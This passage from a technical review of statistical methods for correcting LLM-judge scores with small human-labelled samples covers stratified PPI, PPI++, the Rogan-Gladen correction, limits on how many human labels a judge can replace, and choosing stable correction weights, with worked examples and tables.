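Separate values of λ help when the judge is better at some kinds of item than others. Suppose half the questions are factual and half ask for advice, and the judge's labels correlate with human ones at 0.7 on the first half and 0.1 on the second. If the labels are otherwise alike in both halves, 200 human labels give the precision of 238 human labels used alone with a shared λ of 0.4, and of 267 with separate values of 0.7 and 0.1. But each λ is then estimated from fewer labels, only 20 if there are ten groups.

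An evaluator can also label more items in the groups where the judge is less reliable. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of h − λ × f within it. In the example, this moves 16 labels from the factual questions to the advice questions and raises the effective sample size only from 267 to 274. The standard deviation is unknown before labelling, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. A bad estimate wastes labels, but the intervals remain valid in large samples because the formula accounts for how many labels each group received.

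They tested StratPPI on a set of 2,727 summaries called Seahorse, on answers from a question-answering system, and on photographs of galaxies. The table shows the largest improvements over PPI++ in each, as reductions in the width of a 95% interval compared with human labels alone:

| Data | PPI++ | StratPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10% | 20% |
| Question answering | 20% | 30% |
| Galaxies | 25% | 35% |

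On the summaries, 300 human labels with StratPPI gave about as narrow an interval as 600 without a judge. This corresponds to a 29% reduction in width with the same number of labels, so the result presumably comes from a different sample size than the 20% in the table.

The judges in these tests were models trained for the task. In an appendix, Fisch and colleagues tried a prompted judge, Gemini Ultra, on Chatbot Arena votes between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Grouping still helped, but the judge's confidence was poorly calibrated. With larger human samples, the rule for distributing labels became too aggressive and less effective.

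### Grouping without a correction

Once the items are in groups, correcting the judge's scores may be unnecessary. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sort items into ten groups by the judge's score, label the same proportion of each, and average the human labels, weighting each group by its size. This method uses the judge's scores only to form the groups, and it has no λ to fit.

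Liu and colleagues compared other methods with this simple design on datasets that people had fully labelled, using a quarter of the human labels. They measured mean squared error, the average squared distance from the result with all the labels. In the table, the simple design has an error of 1. The third column uses the best possible λ for each group, which an evaluator could know only by having every human label.

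| Data and judge | Random human sample | Simple design plus best correction | Simple design with confidence-based label numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, Mistral | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Chatbot Arena, Mistral | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot Arena, Qwen | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 1.42 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen | 1.62 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

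Grouping by score and correcting the sample provide nearly the same benefit, so using both adds little. On the preference data, correcting an ungrouped random sample reduced the error by 5–38%, compared with 7–38% from grouping. An evaluator who already has a random human sample can therefore correct it, while one who has not yet collected labels can group by score and skip the correction.

Using the judge's confidence to allocate human labels was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect ranged from halving the error to increasing it by 72%. In the worst case, the judge scored one group of answers close to 1, so the rule cut that group's human labels from 25 to 5. People found that the cited evidence supported only 77% of those answers, so five labels were too few. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less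 extreme reduced it in 20.

Choosing individual items did no better against the simple design. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) modifies Zrnic and Candès's method to protect against bad uncertainty estimates. In Liu and colleagues' test with about 250 labels per system, this version beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple design for only four. It also went over its label budget in 48% of runs. A version of the original method with a strict label budget beat the simple design for seven systems.

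Liu and colleagues also tried spending part of the budget on a pilot and using its results to decide where the remaining labels should go. When they averaged all the labels in a group without accounting for the pilot's influence, 95% intervals had coverage of only 75–91%. Blending these estimates with ones based on the judge's scores gave a smaller error than the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but coverage was still only 88–94%.

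More accurate scores for most systems do not always produce a better ranking. With 250 labels per system, the confidence-based scores had lower error for 13 of the 19 systems, but they ranked the best system first in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for the simple design. With 100 labels per system, they ranked the wrong system first in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for the simple design.

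## Correcting for the judge's error rates instead

All the corrections so far compare the judge's average with the human average. Another method treats the judge like an imperfect medical test. Such a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are sick. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula that uses the test's error rates to recover the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

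### From error rates to a corrected score

Suppose the judge passes or fails each answer, and people can say whether the answer is really correct. Two numbers describe the judge:

- q1, the chance that it passes a correct answer (its sensitivity)
- q0, the chance that it fails a wrong answer (its specificity)

For a win rate, a "correct" item is one where people preferred chatbot A, and a "pass" is a verdict for A.

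Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes a fraction q1 of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so on average

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If p = 0.6, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the estimate is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, the judge passes 45 of them and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, which makes 60 passes and matches p.

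With these error rates, the judge's own score is too high for any model that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any model that is right more often.

### The interval around the estimate

Nobody knows q1 and q0 exactly, so the evaluator estimates them from the human sample. Let m1 be the number of correct answers in it and m0 the number of wrong ones, with N answers in the judge-only set. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

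[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The first term comes from noise in the judge's pass rate, and the other two from uncertainty about its error rates. For small samples, the method adds one pass and one fail to the counts used to estimate each error rate, and about two of each to the counts used to estimate p. It also shifts the centre of the interval slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. With 10,000 judge labels and a human sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval in the example runs from 0.41 to 0.59.

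In simulations that used these error rates with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, coverage stayed close to 95% for all 21 values of θ from 0 to 1.

The interval is reliable, but it is also wide. The table applies each method's large-sample formula to the same example, with 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels:

| Method | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.1 points |
| Human sample alone | 6.9 points |
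| PPI | 6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 5.5 points |

Here the evaluator would get a better estimate of θ from the human labels alone than from the Rogan-Gladen correction. The formula uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of correct answers in the human sample, which is direct evidence about θ and the starting point of PPI++.

### Which answers people should label

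The two error rates rarely contribute equally to the width, so Lee and colleagues propose dividing the human labels unevenly between correct and wrong answers. When q0 and q1 are close to 1, the best ratio is roughly

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

The evaluator first labels a small pilot sample, such as ten answers of each kind, to estimate the error rates, then applies the rule to the rest of the budget.

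For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same judge as before gives p = 0.84. With 200 human labels, the rule assigns about 50 to wrong answers and 150 to correct ones. If the judge-only set is very large, this gives a half-width of 7.5 points, compared with 8.9 for an equal split. But a plain random sample, with about 20 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, would give 7.4 points. Lee and colleagues compare their rule only with the equal split.

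The rule is also hard to follow because it sorts answers by their human labels, so people must label the answers first. If only 10% of answers are wrong, people must label about 500 to find 50 wrong ones. The rule is practical mainly when the evaluator already has answers known to be right or wrong.

Sorting by the judge's verdict is easier, since every answer has one, but it biases the Rogan-Gladen estimate. In the example with θ = 0.5, if people label 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, about 75 of the passed answers and 12.5 of the failed ones will be correct. Calculating q1 and q0 from this sample gives 0.86 and 0.78. The resulting estimate of θ is 0.595, almost as high as the judge's own 0.60.

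These 200 labels are still useful with a different calculation. The judge passes 60% of all answers, and 75% of those are correct. It fails the other 40%, and 12.5% of those are correct. The true share of correct answers is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125, or 0.50. This is the grouped design that Liu and colleagues tested, with the verdicts as the groups. The best division assigns about two thirds of the labels to passed answers and gives a half-width of 5.4 points.

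### The efficient estimator

The same idea leads to what Chen and colleagues call the efficient estimator. It replaces each verdict with the probability that an answer with that verdict is correct, here 0.75 for a pass and 0.125 for a fail, and averages these probabilities over all the answers. It estimates the probabilities from a random sample of human-labeled answers, then adds to the overall average the average gap remaining between the human labels and the probabilities in that sample.

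They prove that, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator that uses only these labels has a smaller variance. With two possible labels, PPI++ matches this variance if λ is set to its best value. For a large judge-only set, that value is the difference between the two probabilities (0.625 in the example). Fitting θ, q1 and q0 together by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed labels most probable, is equally precise. Plain PPI is less precise than these methods, and Rogan-Gladen is less precise than plain PPI for any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

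The efficient estimator can give narrower intervals than PPI++ when the judge assigns grades. In one simulation, the judge sorted items into grades 1, 2 and 3. The true average quality was 1 for the first group, 2 for the second, and a value varied from 3 to 9 for the third. All the corrections had roughly the right coverage, and their intervals were about equally wide when the true averages rose in equal steps. As the third group's average rose above 3, methods that learned a separate value for each grade gave the narrowest intervals, because a single λ gives every step up in grade the same value.

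### Why a weak judge makes the interval explode

The Rogan-Gladen correction magnifies errors in p because it divides by q0 + q1 − 1, the judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on wrong ones. At q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, this denominator is 0.6, so an error of one point in p becomes 1.7 points in the estimate. At q0 = q1 = 0.6, it is 0.2, and the same error becomes five points. If the denominator is zero, the judge passes the same share of answers however good the model is, so its verdicts provide no information about θ.

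For such a judge, PPI++ sets λ near zero and relies almost entirely on the human labels, but Rogan-Gladen has no way to reduce its reliance on the judge. When the judge-only set is very large, the variance formulas imply that the Rogan-Gladen interval is 1/ρ times as wide as the PPI++ interval, where ρ is again the correlation between human and judge labels. It is 1.6 times as wide in the main example, where ρ is 0.61, and five times as wide when ρ is 0.2.

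Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The true share ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the judge's q0 and q1 ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. When q0 and q1 were equal, PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave 90% intervals typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI's. When both were 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++'s.

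Both figures are more extreme than they would be for two evenly matched chatbots. With a true win rate of 0.5 and 200 human labels, the variance formulas give PPI++ intervals that are only 25% narrower than plain PPI intervals when q0 = q1 = 0.6, and 14% narrower when both are 0.8. The PPI++ interval at 0.6 is 11 points wide, so an interval ten times as wide would not fit between 0 and 100%.

Small human samples make the denominator even less reliable. With 20 human labels split evenly between the two classes and q0 = q1 = 0.6, the true denominator is 0.2, but its estimate has a standard error of about 0.22. By the normal approximation, the estimate would be negative in nearly one sample in five, and the judge would appear to be worse than chance.

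### Results on Chatbot Arena votes

Chen and colleagues also used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes, and the true win rates were all between 45% and 52%. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. For each pair, Chen and colleagues randomly chose 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as the human sample, and they repeated the split 1,000 times.

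| Method | Width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | not comparable | from 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35–44 points | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27–30 points | close to 90% |

A win rate lies between 0 and 100%, so an interval 76 points wide gives very little information. On the Qwen votes, the estimates of q0 and q1 for each judge added up to 1.14. The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, was therefore 0.14, and its standard error was about the same size.

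The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval 24 to 26 percentage points wide, slightly narrower than the interval from the best method in the table. With so few votes and such weak judges, none of these corrections seems to have improved on counting the human votes.

Lee and colleagues had an easier task, with six older chatbots whose win rates ranged from 21% for LLaMA-13B to 85% for GPT-4. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the human sample, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and covered the true win rate in 95 to 99 of 100 splits. The correction also removed most of the judge's bias for all six chatbots.

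Its effect on the ranking depended on the judge. The table shows how often the estimates put all six chatbots in the right order:

| Judge | Votes in the human sample | Judge alone | With Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the chatbots well, so the correction mostly added noise until the human sample was larger. (The judge's own result fell from 86% to 61% in the last row because fewer votes remained for it to score.)

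Lee and colleagues also worked out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than using the same number of human labels alone. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then the true share must be near 0.5. The judge's correlation ρ must be at least 0.71, at which point PPI++ would already halve the number of human labels needed. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes between Alpaca-13B and other chatbots, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark on which they estimated GPT-4's win rate.

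### When the human sample comes from somewhere else

Ignoring the share of correct answers in the human sample makes the estimate less precise, but keeps it valid when that share is different in the test set. The shares will differ when an evaluator reuses labels from an older, weaker model or deliberately collects many wrong answers. The judge's error rates must still be the same in both sets, meaning that the fraction of correct answers it passes doesn't change between them, and neither does the fraction of wrong answers it passes.

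The next table shows both kinds of change, with samples large enough that chance error is negligible. In both cases, 50% of the test-set answers are truly correct, and the human sample comes from a population where q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. In the first case, 75% of the answers in the human sample are correct, and the judge's error rates are the same on the test set. In the second case, 50% of the answers in the human sample are correct, but the judge is more lenient on the test set, where q0 = 0.5.

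| Estimate | Share of correct answers differs | Judge's error rate differs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Human sample alone | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| PPI | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PPI++ | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Rogan-Gladen is exactly right in the first case but the worst of the three corrections in the second. PPI++ does worse than plain PPI in the first case because it relies more on the human average, which is misleading there.

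Lee and colleagues simulated only the first kind of change, keeping the true share at 0.5 in the test set and varying it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the human sample. Of the corrections they tried, including PPI, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets. But a judge's error rates also depend on the questions and answers it grades. Self-preference, for example, lowers q0 for models from the judge's own family. Harder questions can lower both the share of correct answers and the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and type of prompt may matter, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. This protects against a change in the mix of lengths, but leaves fewer human labels for estimating each group's error rates.

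### Setting limits on the error rates

An evaluator who has used a judge before may know roughly how often it errs. In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to restrict the judge's two error rates to set ranges, and fit them together with the true share by maximum likelihood. Without the ranges, the method performed about as well as PPI++, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts.

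Knowing the error rates exactly would shrink the half-width in the main example from 5.5 points to 1.6, because the 10,000 judge labels would then be almost direct evidence about θ. Knowing only a range for each rate helps less. If the evaluator knows that q0 is between 0.65 and 0.75 and q1 between 0.85 and 0.95, a pass rate of 0.60 puts θ between 0.42 and 0.58. This adds little for an evaluator with 200 human labels, but it helps one with only 50, whose PPI++ interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.61.

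The experiments show the same pattern. When Shen and colleagues simulated their method with correct ranges, its advantage over PPI++ in mean squared error was largest when the ranges were tight, there were few human labels or the judge was poor. Cutting off the PPI++ estimate at the limits implied by the ranges helped less than their method did.

They also tested the method with ranges taken from another task. A small Qwen model classified toxic comments, and Llama-3.1-8B judged whether each classification was wrong. The test used 50 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and the ranges came from the same two models' results on a hate-speech dataset. The method again had the lowest error of the practical methods, but this was an easy test because the judge performed similarly on both datasets. It caught 94.8% of the classifier's mistakes on the hate-speech data and 93.9% on the toxic comments,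 and its false-alarm rates differed by only a percentage point.

A wrong limit causes a bias that more data cannot remove. If the evaluator fixes q0 at 0.75 in the main example when it is really 0.70, the estimate settles near 0.537 instead of 0.50, and the model's formula gives a half-width of only 1.4 points. Collecting ten times as many labels of both kinds would narrow the interval further without correcting the estimate. In a later version of the paper, Shen and colleagues show that the bias in this case persists as both samples grow.

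Wider ranges are safer. In simulations with 50 human labels, tight ranges centred far from the true error rates could make the method as inaccurate as PPI++ or worse, while ranges three times as wide kept much of its advantage.

The later version derives the ranges from the human sample, so it doesn't rely on another task, but it also adds no new information. Chen and colleagues' result implies that any gain over PPI++ from such ranges should disappear in large samples.

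### Choosing between the corrections

If people have labelled a random sample of the answers being evaluated, PPI++ is the better choice, or the efficient estimator if the judge gives grades. Limits on the judge's error rates are worth adding when there are only a few dozen human labels, provided the limits come from outside evidence and are wide enough to allow for the judge behaving differently on the new task.

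Rogan-Gladen is useful mainly for reusing old labels on a new model, since the old human average is weak evidence about that model. How informative the old labels are depends on the judge. If the true share is about 0.5 in both sets, the large-sample formulas imply that 200 old labels are as informative as 120 new ones at the example's correlation of 0.61. They are as informative as about 50 new labels at a correlation of 0.45, roughly the level implied by Boyeau and colleagues' Chatbot Arena results, and about 8 at 0.2.

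This holds only if the error rates carry over, and checking that requires new human labels. With 60 new labels, half of them on wrong answers, the estimate of q0 has a standard error of about 8 points. A drop in q0 from 0.70 to 0.50 would look suspicious, but a drop to 0.65 would usually go unnoticed, even though it would move the Rogan-Gladen estimate by 4 points. In the main example, PPI++ with the same 60 labels would give a half-width of about 10 points, compared with 9 for Rogan-Gladen with the 200 old labels, and would not require the error rates to stay the same.

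## How many human labels a judge can replace

Most of the gains reported so far fall well short of doubling the effective sample size. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased correction can more than double it when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. In that case, 200 human labels combined with any number of judge labels give an estimate no more precise than 400 human labels would.

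### Where the factor of two comes from

The theorem covers pass/fail evaluations with a random human sample. Let b be the model's true score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and let the agreement be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. The theorem assumes that the agreement is at least 0.5 and no higher than b. On yes/no questions, a judge can grade by answering the question itself and comparing the two answers. The agreement is then the judge's own accuracy, so the upper bound means that the judge is no better at the task than the model.

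The proof first shows that no unbiased estimator built from these labels has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best λ, which multiplies the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for large samples, but this one holds for any sample size. Doubling the effective sample size therefore requires ρ² to be at least 1/2, and the proof then shows that ρ² cannot exceed 1/2 under the assumption.

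For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes passes 800 answers, all of them right, and fails 200, of which half are right. Once the verdict is known, the remaining variance is 0 for a pass and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a fail. Since a fifth of the answers fail, the average is 0.05. Without a judge the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so this judge multiplies the effective sample size by 0.09/0.05, or 1.8.

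In general, let r be the probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict. The remaining variance is the average of r(1 − r). Dorner and colleagues show that this average is at least (1 − b)/2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model. The variance without a judge is b(1 − b), and dividing one by the other gives

largest possible gain = 2b

The limit therefore approaches two only for a nearly perfect model. It is 1.6 for a model that scores 80% and 1.2 for one that scores 60%.

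High agreement doesn't guarantee even these gains. If a judge passes 90% of this model's answers at random, it agrees with 82% of the human labels and has no bias on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct. The gain is also small if the judge answers correctly only questions that the model also gets right. For yes/no questions, the limit then falls to 1.125.

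Uncorrected scores from such a judge rank models in reverse order. Suppose the judge answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and two models answer those same questions correctly plus another 5% and 15% of the total, respectively. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong because they differ from its own, and marks the models' wrong answers as correct because they match its own. It therefore gives the model with 85% accuracy a score of 95% and the model with 95% accuracy a score of 85%.

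### What the limit means for win rates

Dorner and colleagues include chatbot comparisons among the uses of their theorem, but its assumption suits accuracy better than win rates. An excellent chatbot may win only 55% of its votes because its opponents are also excellent. A judge that agrees with 75% of the voters then breaks the assumption, and the theorem does not apply.

The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies. If wins divide evenly and the judge errs equally in both directions, it must agree with about 85% of individual human votes to double the effective sample size. GPT-4o-mini probably agreed with about 71% of votes on Chatbot Arena.

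Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on MT-bench with GPT-4 as the judge. It came close to two for some chatbots but never exceeded it. Judges on this benchmark agree with experts about 85% of the time, so most of these cases probably fall outside the theorem. The result is about what the formula gives for evenly matched chatbots. Using the experts' majority vote and dropping ties also favoured the judge.

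### Experiments on questions with known answers

Dorner and colleagues tested several leading models of 2024 as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The judge answered each question itself and marked a model's answer correct if the two answers matched. The judges' grades could not double the effective size of the human sample, and often fell far short of that, except when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Even GPT-4 could not double it when grading the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the strongest model in the experiment could not double it when grading the weakest.

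With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using its probabilities instead of its hard choices raised the gain for every model. The gain remained below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

Splitting the test into its 57 subjects could in principle help, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. The gain from GPT-4's verdicts on two stronger models stayed below two in every subject, but the gain from Claude's verdicts on GPT-4 exceeded two in six subjects.

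### When a judge can save more

The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is four, and if it makes a quarter as many, the limit is eight. The MMLU results suggest that real judges stay well below these limits.

A judge can be more accurate than a stronger model if grading is easier than answering. Checking an answer against a key is usually easier than solving the problem, so a judge with the key may be able to grade a model that would outscore it on an exam. Dorner and colleagues also expect larger savings where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. A reward model trained on many human votes could offer such savings, but only to the extent that it predicts individual votes better than a prompted judge does.

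Other exceptions come from changing the method. The theorem covers estimators that must learn the judge's error rates from the human sample, so it doesn't apply if the evaluator already knows something about those rates, as in the method of Shen and colleagues. It also assumes that every item is equally likely to get a human label. Gligorić and colleagues instead used the judge's confidence to choose which items humans would label. This more than doubled the effective sample size for estimating two effects of word choice, but not for estimating simple proportions, which are more like a benchmark score.

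A judge can also rank models well without scoring them accurately. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because its random mistakes lowered every score without favouring any model. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compares the cost of finding the top K items in a ranking. A frontier judge found all of them for about $0.42, while a cheap judge with a bias correction found most of them for less. This comparison is about the cost of judges, so it doesn't change how many human labels a score needs.

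### Why high agreement can mean more false findings

High agreement between a judge and humans is a poor reason to skip the correction, even though correcting saves at most half the human labels in many cases. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, its ranking is therefore certain to be right only for models more than 30 points apart.

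Arawjo measured the consequences for statistical tests. He simulated experiments in which two or more groups had the same true quality, so a test should find a difference only 5% of the time. He then ran the tests on scores from biased judges and compared the rate of false positives with several measures of human-judge agreement:

- For ratings on a five-point scale, the rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80–0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only above 0.99.
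- For continuous scores, it kept rising with the correlation between human and judge.
- For pass/fail labels, it fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

Agreement measures can stay high even when a judge is consistently biased. Correlation doesn't change if the judge adds the same amount to every score, and weighted kappa falls only slightly if that amount is small compared with the spread of the scores.

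The other reason is that noise hides bias from the test. Take two groups of 200 answers with equal human averages and a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a judge that adds 0.2 points to one group. By the normal approximation, the false-positive rate depends on how much random noise the judge also adds:

| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Correlation with human scores | False positives |
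|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 48% |
| 0 | over 0.99 | 52% |

The bias is the same in every row. A noisy judge makes the groups' averages so uncertain that a gap of 0.2 is usually not statistically significant, but the same gap looks real when the judge is precise. With agreement measures that do penalise bias, the risk eventually falls as agreement rises, but only when the values are so close to 1 that they leave little room for bias.

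Bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated a test of new style rules that raised the quality of written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. The rules also shortened the text, and the judge gave longer text higher scores. On 60 items, the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per version put the new version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, so the judge would have passed a routine check.

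Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common tests, including four that use ranks instead of averages. Across 2,046 simulated scenarios for each test, with several kinds of bias at once, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

### Why λ is unstable with few labels

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes the best λ, which an evaluator has to estimate. With few human labels, error in that estimate can reduce precision more than the judge improves it.

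When scores are roughly normal and the judge-only set is very large, a standard result for control variates gives the variance of the estimate as

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²) × (n − 2)/(n − 3)

The last factor is the variance added by estimating λ, which is 6% with 20 human labels. At that sample size, the judge helps if its correlation with the human labels is above about 0.24. With 10 labels, the correlation must be above 0.35. So for well-behaved scores, PPI++ does worse than human labels alone only if the judge is poor or the sample is tiny.

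Adding a judge's labels to a small human sample does not always reduce error. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested PPI++ on more than 50,000 answers from several chatbots, which people had labelled as refusals or not. They repeatedly drew a small human sample and 1,000 judge-only answers, and measured the average error in the estimated refusal rate. PPI++ had about 30% less error than human labels alone on one chatbot's answers, but up to 20% more on another's. The best λ was similar for both chatbots, but the variance of the judge's labels was twice as large for the first.

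The variance of the judge's labels matters because λ is the covariance between human and judge labels divided by that variance. When the judge's labels barely vary within the human-labeled sample, a chance covariance produces a very large λ.

In an extreme example, people label 25% of answers as refusals. The judge scores 5% of answers near 1 and the rest around 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01 among those low scores. More than a third of random samples of 20 answers contain none of the high scores. In those samples, λ depends on meaningless differences among the low scores, and a chance correlation of typical size makes it about 10 or −10. The judge's average is also about 5 points higher on the judge-only set than on such a sample, so the correction moves the estimate by about 50 points.

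The ppi_py package keeps λ between 0 and 1, so the correction could move the estimate by at most 5 points. Eyre and Madras did not limit λ in their tests, though they acknowledge that doing so may help. Their 20% figure may therefore overstate the risk for ppi_py users.

Their formula for the extra variance also gives too large a value. One of its terms grows with the square of the judge's average score, although adding a constant to all the judge's scores wouldn't change the estimate. The derivation leaves out a covariance that cancels this term. When λ is estimated on separate data, as they assume, the extra variance is the variance of λ times τ²(1/n + 1/N), where τ is the standard deviation of the judge's labels. The experiments don't depend on the formula.

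### Steadier ways to choose λ

Eyre and Madras treat choosing λ as a regression that predicts human labels from judge labels, and they apply two existing methods for regression with little data.

The first, Ridge-PPI, adds a constant α to the denominator:

λ = covariance of human and judge labels / (variance of judge labels + α)

In the example above, an α of 0.01 would reduce a λ of 10 to about 0.1, and the estimate would move by half a point instead of 50. In a sample with a representative share of high scores, the same α would lower λ by only about 18%. The method chooses α by cross-validation, fitting λ on part of the human sample and testing it on the rest.

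The second, Sigmoid-PPI, replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve that turns each judge score into a probability between 0 and 1, so it can't produce the extreme values that a steep line can. It then corrects the average of these probabilities the same way plain PPI corrects the judge's labels.

Ridge-PPI and Sigmoid-PPI both had about 10% less error than human labels alone on the answers where PPI++ had failed. On the refusal data as a whole, the largest reductions in error were a quarter or more. The benefit over human labels alone was largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels Ridge-PPI became nearly the same as PPI++. Sigmoid-PPI could do worse than human labels alone when the human sample was about as large as the set scored only by the judge, so Eyre and Madras recommend it only for small samples.

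Arawjo's adjusted tuning follows the same idea. It pulls the estimated λ toward a target, also estimated from the human labels, and accounts for how much λ would vary between samples. The adjustment shrinks as the human sample grows. When the judge is very good, the adjustment makes λ too low, and the tests lose a few percentage points of power (the chance of detecting a real difference).

### Advice for small evaluations

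With fewer than 100 items, even the ordinary confidence interval can be wrong before any judge is involved. Arawjo compared methods on simulated data and on samples from large benchmarks, and recommends these 95% intervals:

| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| Share of answers that pass | Wilson |
| Difference in pass rates on the same items | Bonett-Price |
| Average of continuous scores, or a difference on the same items | t-interval on a logit scale |
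| Difference in ratings on the same items | a Bayesian interval, or the logit t-interval if PPI corrects the judge |

He advises against the bootstrap at this size. Most versions gave intervals that were too narrow, and for differences in pass rates none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

One test used real results from eight prompts for sorting support tickets. In draws of 20 tickets, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best one 43% of the time. In about 90% of draws, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals for the differences between prompts did not contain the true difference, even though the intervals had been widened for multiple comparisons. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of draws, but they were so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3%. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%.

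For judges, Arawjo suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in his simulations increased the effective sample size by about 57% on average, compared with about 130% at 0.6. He considers a judge not worth using if its ρ² is below 0.2, because the gain in the worst case was only 6%. GPT-4o-mini on Chatbot Arena had a ρ² of roughly 0.2, for which the large-sample formula gives a gain of 25%. That may be worthwhile for a leaderboard with thousands of human votes and cheap judge labels, but with 30 human labels it is equivalent to adding only seven or eight more. Even with a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels among 300 judged items give an effective sample size of 47.

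PPI also gives too narrow an interval when the judge is right on every item in a small sample. It estimates the judge's error as zero, so the interval doesn't allow for any, even though 30 agreements out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. The software doesn't yet guard against this. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition to the human sample, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low. These leave the estimated bias at zero but widen the interval.

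### When several answers are defensible

All of these corrections pull the judge's average toward the human labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, question whether each item has one correct label. Two people may reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and a single rater may find both answers defensible. If the form accepts only one answer, the data don't record that the rater also found the other acceptable.

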